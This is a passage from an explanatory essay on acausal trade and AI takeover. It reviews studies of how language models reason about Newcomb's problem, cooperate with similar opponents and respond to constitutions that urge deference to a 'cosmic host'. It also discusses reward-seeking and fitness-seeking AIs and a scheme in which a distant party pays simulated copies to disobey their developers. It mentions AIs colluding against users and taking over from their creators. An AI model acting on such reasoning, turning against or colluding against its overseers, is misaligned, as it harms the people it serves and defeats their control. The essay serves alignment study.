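A scan's value to the creators depends on how likely somebody is to run it. Greenblatt agrees that a mind nobody ever restarts is dead, but thinks running uploads takes so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. If the AI waited for aliens to provide that motive, the creators might remain switched off for hundreds of millions of years.

### Whether the bargain is worth making

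People who agree about all these probabilities can still disagree about whether winners should give up resources. Suppose humanity has an even chance of keeping control, and must give up ten planets if it wins in order to keep one if it loses. If the takeover itself kills nobody, this trade raises the chance that the people now alive survive from a half to nearly one, which appeals to someone who mainly wants that. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, would object to an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets that happy people could have filled.

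The disagreement grows if the winners have to compensate for delay, because the three or four galaxies at stake contain nearly two trillion stars. Matolcsi says the utilitarian part of him has no interest in the deal, and that keeping only Earth would still be a huge tragedy. But he criticises people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but would refuse to give up a billionth of the future to prevent it. He thinks they should admit that they care mainly about what humanity could do with the universe.

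Even a total utilitarian might want to bargain with some AIs. An AI with horrifying goals could fill its territory with suffering, and Matolcsi suggests offering it a large amount elsewhere if it commits to not doing so. An AI that wants only to survive might give up almost the whole universe in return for a protected corner of it, which would be an excellent bargain for anyone who wants to fill the rest with happy lives.

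## Do existing AI models reason in these ways?

Greenblatt estimates that acausal trade would probably make it worthwhile for an AI to spare people, but only if the AI cares about such trade. Nobody can ask a superintelligence whether it cares, but researchers can test the language models behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Which decision theory do models favour?

Much of the evidence comes from a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Some questions test whether a model can work out what CDT or EDT would recommend (capability), and others test which recommendation the model itself prefers (attitude). The project page *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* reports 81 attitude questions.

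*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld's team with first showing that more capable models lean more towards EDT. It also quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7. According to the review *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the results for different models lie almost on a straight line. If the trend continued, a superintelligence would probably accept that its own choice can be evidence about a stronger entity's choice.

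But the trend may not be towards EDT in particular. In comments on the review, researchers who worked on the questions point out that EDT and FDT nearly always agree on them, so the results fit a trend towards FDT equally well. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. This ambiguity barely weakens the ranking argument, since either theory can support cooperation between agents who reason alike. It matters more for bargains that the AI must keep after learning that it has won, because an ordinary EDT agent would break them. Only a few questions, such as counterfactual mugging, separate updateless theories from ordinary EDT, and the researchers tentatively plan to add more.

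Emery Cooper, one of those researchers, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT can't explain the disagreement. Cooper left out another 16 questions that also measure something else. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent reason more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer but may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

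Once models have mastered the capability questions, the scores also can't show whether still greater ability would bring them closer to EDT. Yudkowsky notes that Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model, gets nearly all of these questions right but is far from endorsing every EDT answer.

A model's answers to a questionnaire have no real consequences, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a planet at stake. Models also learn from decades of arguments about Newcomb's problem. Writers who take acausal cooperation seriously mostly reject CDT, and some, like Matolcsi, write partly for future AIs to read. A more capable model might lean towards EDT because it has found a better argument, or because it reproduces these writers' views more accurately.

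### Cooperating with a similar opponent

A prisoner's dilemma comes closer to a real choice. In their first experiment, Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round and gave each one an invented score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar its opponent was to it. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the similarity score rises |
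|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches abruptly to cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves gradually to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then returns to defection |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
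| GPT-4o | Mixes both | Mixes both, cooperating slightly more |

Six of the nine models therefore behave roughly as an EDT agent would, and reach full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. Kundu and colleagues also propose a theory in which the score is the probability that the other player would change its choice along with you. Under that theory, with their payoffs, cooperation is the only stable outcome once the score exceeds 50 per cent, so these models needed a slightly higher score than the theory requires. However, ten answers give only a rough measure, because a model that cooperates three times out of four on average would still cooperate all ten times in about one experiment in eighteen.

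The models' written reasoning is more relevant to the AI's case than their cooperation rates. Kundu and colleagues used another model to search this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. So these models can give a selfish reason for cooperating with a similar agent, which is what an AI with no goodwill would need. But GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, and it defected even at 100 per cent similarity.

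The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise. Even these two still cooperated at a score of 100 per cent, one about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

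Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for five of the models. On one very hard exam, the models gave different answers. When the score measured how often their answers agreed, they almost always defected and gained about 2 per cent of the extra payoff that full cooperation would have brought. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher and the models gained about 62 per cent. Much of their cooperation thus came from overestimating how alike they were.

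No one will give a superintelligence a similarity score for an alien superintelligence, so it will have to estimate the similarity itself. It would presumably do this better than present models, and a more accurate estimate could make it less willing to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues cite a more encouraging finding by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) that models cooperate when they expect an opponent to reason as they do, rather than because it is the same model. An alien AI could meet that condition despite having a completely different origin.

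*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models against copies of themselves in a wider range of games and reports that some models benefit from knowing they face a copy, but only in games where both players should do the same thing. In Chicken, where one player should give way, two copies have no way to decide which, and knowing that they are alike can push both towards the same mistake. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, which suggests that the ability comes from training data or later tuning. Models that did well with two possible actions often did badly with three.

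Restraint towards the defeated resembles the games that models handle well, since every conqueror would follow the same rule. Bargaining over the size of the creators' share instead resembles Chicken. If these results carried over to superintelligences, their similarity might help them settle on a simple rule of sparing the weak, but it would do little to prevent the clashes over terms that Kokotajlo fears.

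Cooperation between AIs could also harm their creators, who are not players in the game. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties. The ranking argument does not easily rule out this kind of arrangement among the powerful.

### Can a written constitution make models defer to distant civilisations?

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes another set of experiments, which test whether a written constitution can make a language model defer to Bostrom's cosmic host, the entities whose preferences dominate the cosmos. It is a sequel to the 2026 post that presented Bostrom's case as a ladder of assumptions.

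The author began with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution for Claude. AI delegates representing six ethical outlooks proposed amendments, and these were then combined into documents expressing either 10 or 90 per cent confidence in the host. Models read one of the documents, or none, and then ranked three options for each of 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. One option favoured human welfare, another less suffering, and the third the host's presumed wishes.

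Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18 per cent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7 per cent. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points and Opus's by only 3. Even then, Gemini ranked the host last more often than first. Claude models mostly kept human welfare first, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave priority to reducing suffering. Related models also reacted differently to the same constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved mainly towards the host, while Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often and mostly switched to reducing suffering.

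Most of these figures come from three runs, or 90 answers for each model and document. If the answers were independent, chance could easily produce a change of 3 points but would rarely produce one of 17. Three answers to the same dilemma are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

To test whether Gemini 3 Pro was following the argument or just reacting to talk of aliens and simulations, the author wrote another constitution with no cosmic content, based on choosing policies that many agents could share. It raised Gemini's preference for the host by 25 points, more than the cosmic version did, which suggests that the decision theory mattered. But the new constitution also lacked the cosmic version's strict rule against severe suffering, which had steered models away from the host in some dilemmas. The author suggests also testing Gemini with a document of similar length and structure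 whose reasoning has been scrambled.

Answers to the Newcomb questions offer some support. After reading the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards EDT, Opus 4.5 moved 12 and GPT-5.1 moved 6. One version of the open model OLMo moved towards CDT instead, although it had chosen the host slightly more often in the dilemmas. Gemini also may not have read the constitutions carefully. In two panel discussions based on the 10 per cent constitution, it attributed statements to the document that would fit 90 per cent confidence. Opus and GPT corrected it with quotations, but in one discussion Gemini accused them of making things up.

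These leanings can change from one model version to the next. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its successor chose human welfare more often and its choices shifted by only 12 points under the cosmic constitution. Without any constitution, Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 20 points less often than Opus 4.5. If one update can make this much difference, the tests are a poor guide to a superintelligence that may be built and trained differently.

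Deferring to the host is also not the same as restraint, because the project deliberately used dilemmas in which the host's presumed wishes conflict with ordinary alignment. A model that chooses the host may therefore be sacrificing human welfare. A model that puts people first would spare them without any acausal argument, but the superintelligence at issue gives humans no weight. The experiments thus measure whether models adopt this kind of reasoning, and provide little evidence about whether it would protect defeated creators.

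The dilemma closest to the creators' situation concerns an "Empathy Engine" that runs on the intense suffering of trillions of simulated agents. The cosmic constitution turned several models against the host's option. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length argued that agents across possible worlds could not trust one another if they accepted such suffering as a side effect. This is an acausal argument for protecting the powerless. But the constitution already made preventing severe suffering the top priority, so the model may have produced a cosmic justification for a rule it would have followed anyway.

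### Would an AI that wants reward listen to distant parties?

A paperclip maximiser is only one kind of misaligned AI. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they approve of, and a model might come to pursue the reward itself, though it need not. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, but learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

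Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader class of AIs that want influence through deployment, or something that closely leads to it. It distinguishes them from schemers, which want such influence as a means to a further goal. Satisfying fitness-seekers often takes few resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to take power, could therefore win them over, perhaps even by offering incentives remotely, without access to the AI project.

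A remote incentive might work as follows. Suppose an AI wants only a high score, and its developers give it 1 point for obeying them and nothing for disobeying. A distant party promises to run copies of the AI in the same situation and to give points only to those that disobey. The AI cannot tell whether it is one of these copies. If the distant party gives 10 points, the AI should disobey once it thinks it has more than a one in eleven chance of being a copy, as with Matolcsi's ten planets. But if scores cannot go above 1, that chance must exceed one half, so the distant party would need to run more copies than the developers do. It could instead offer a high score for a longer time, but this would not tempt an AI that cares only about its current task.

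Simulators might find it easier than acausal traders to influence such an AI. Oesterheld notes that an AI that ends up manipulating its own reward may care little about what happens elsewhere in the multiverse. If so, distant civilisations would have nothing to offer it, however closely their choices correlated with its own. After a takeover, the AI would control its own score, unless its world was a simulation whose operators could still change that score. Those operators could give it a reason to spare its creators by offering to reward it for doing so. Before a takeover, the same susceptibility to reward would be dangerous, because someone else could reward the AI for turning against its creators.

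What a distant party would have to offer an AI also depends on why the AI wants reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes instrumental reward-seeking, in which a model pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. A distant party would have to offer that AI whatever it ultimately wants, such as paperclips. The post suggests that current models probably don't seek reward for this reason, and are closer to wanting it for its own sake.

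Højmark and colleagues' method of instilling contrasting beliefs in a model could help to settle whether the model would respond to a distant offer. If a model acts to get reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about what earns reward change. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a future civilisation will reward restraint, and another to believe that it will reward ruthlessness, then give both copies power over weaker agents in a test environment. If the copies behaved differently, that would show that the model responds to distant incentives it already believes in, but not whether a superintelligence would believe in them.
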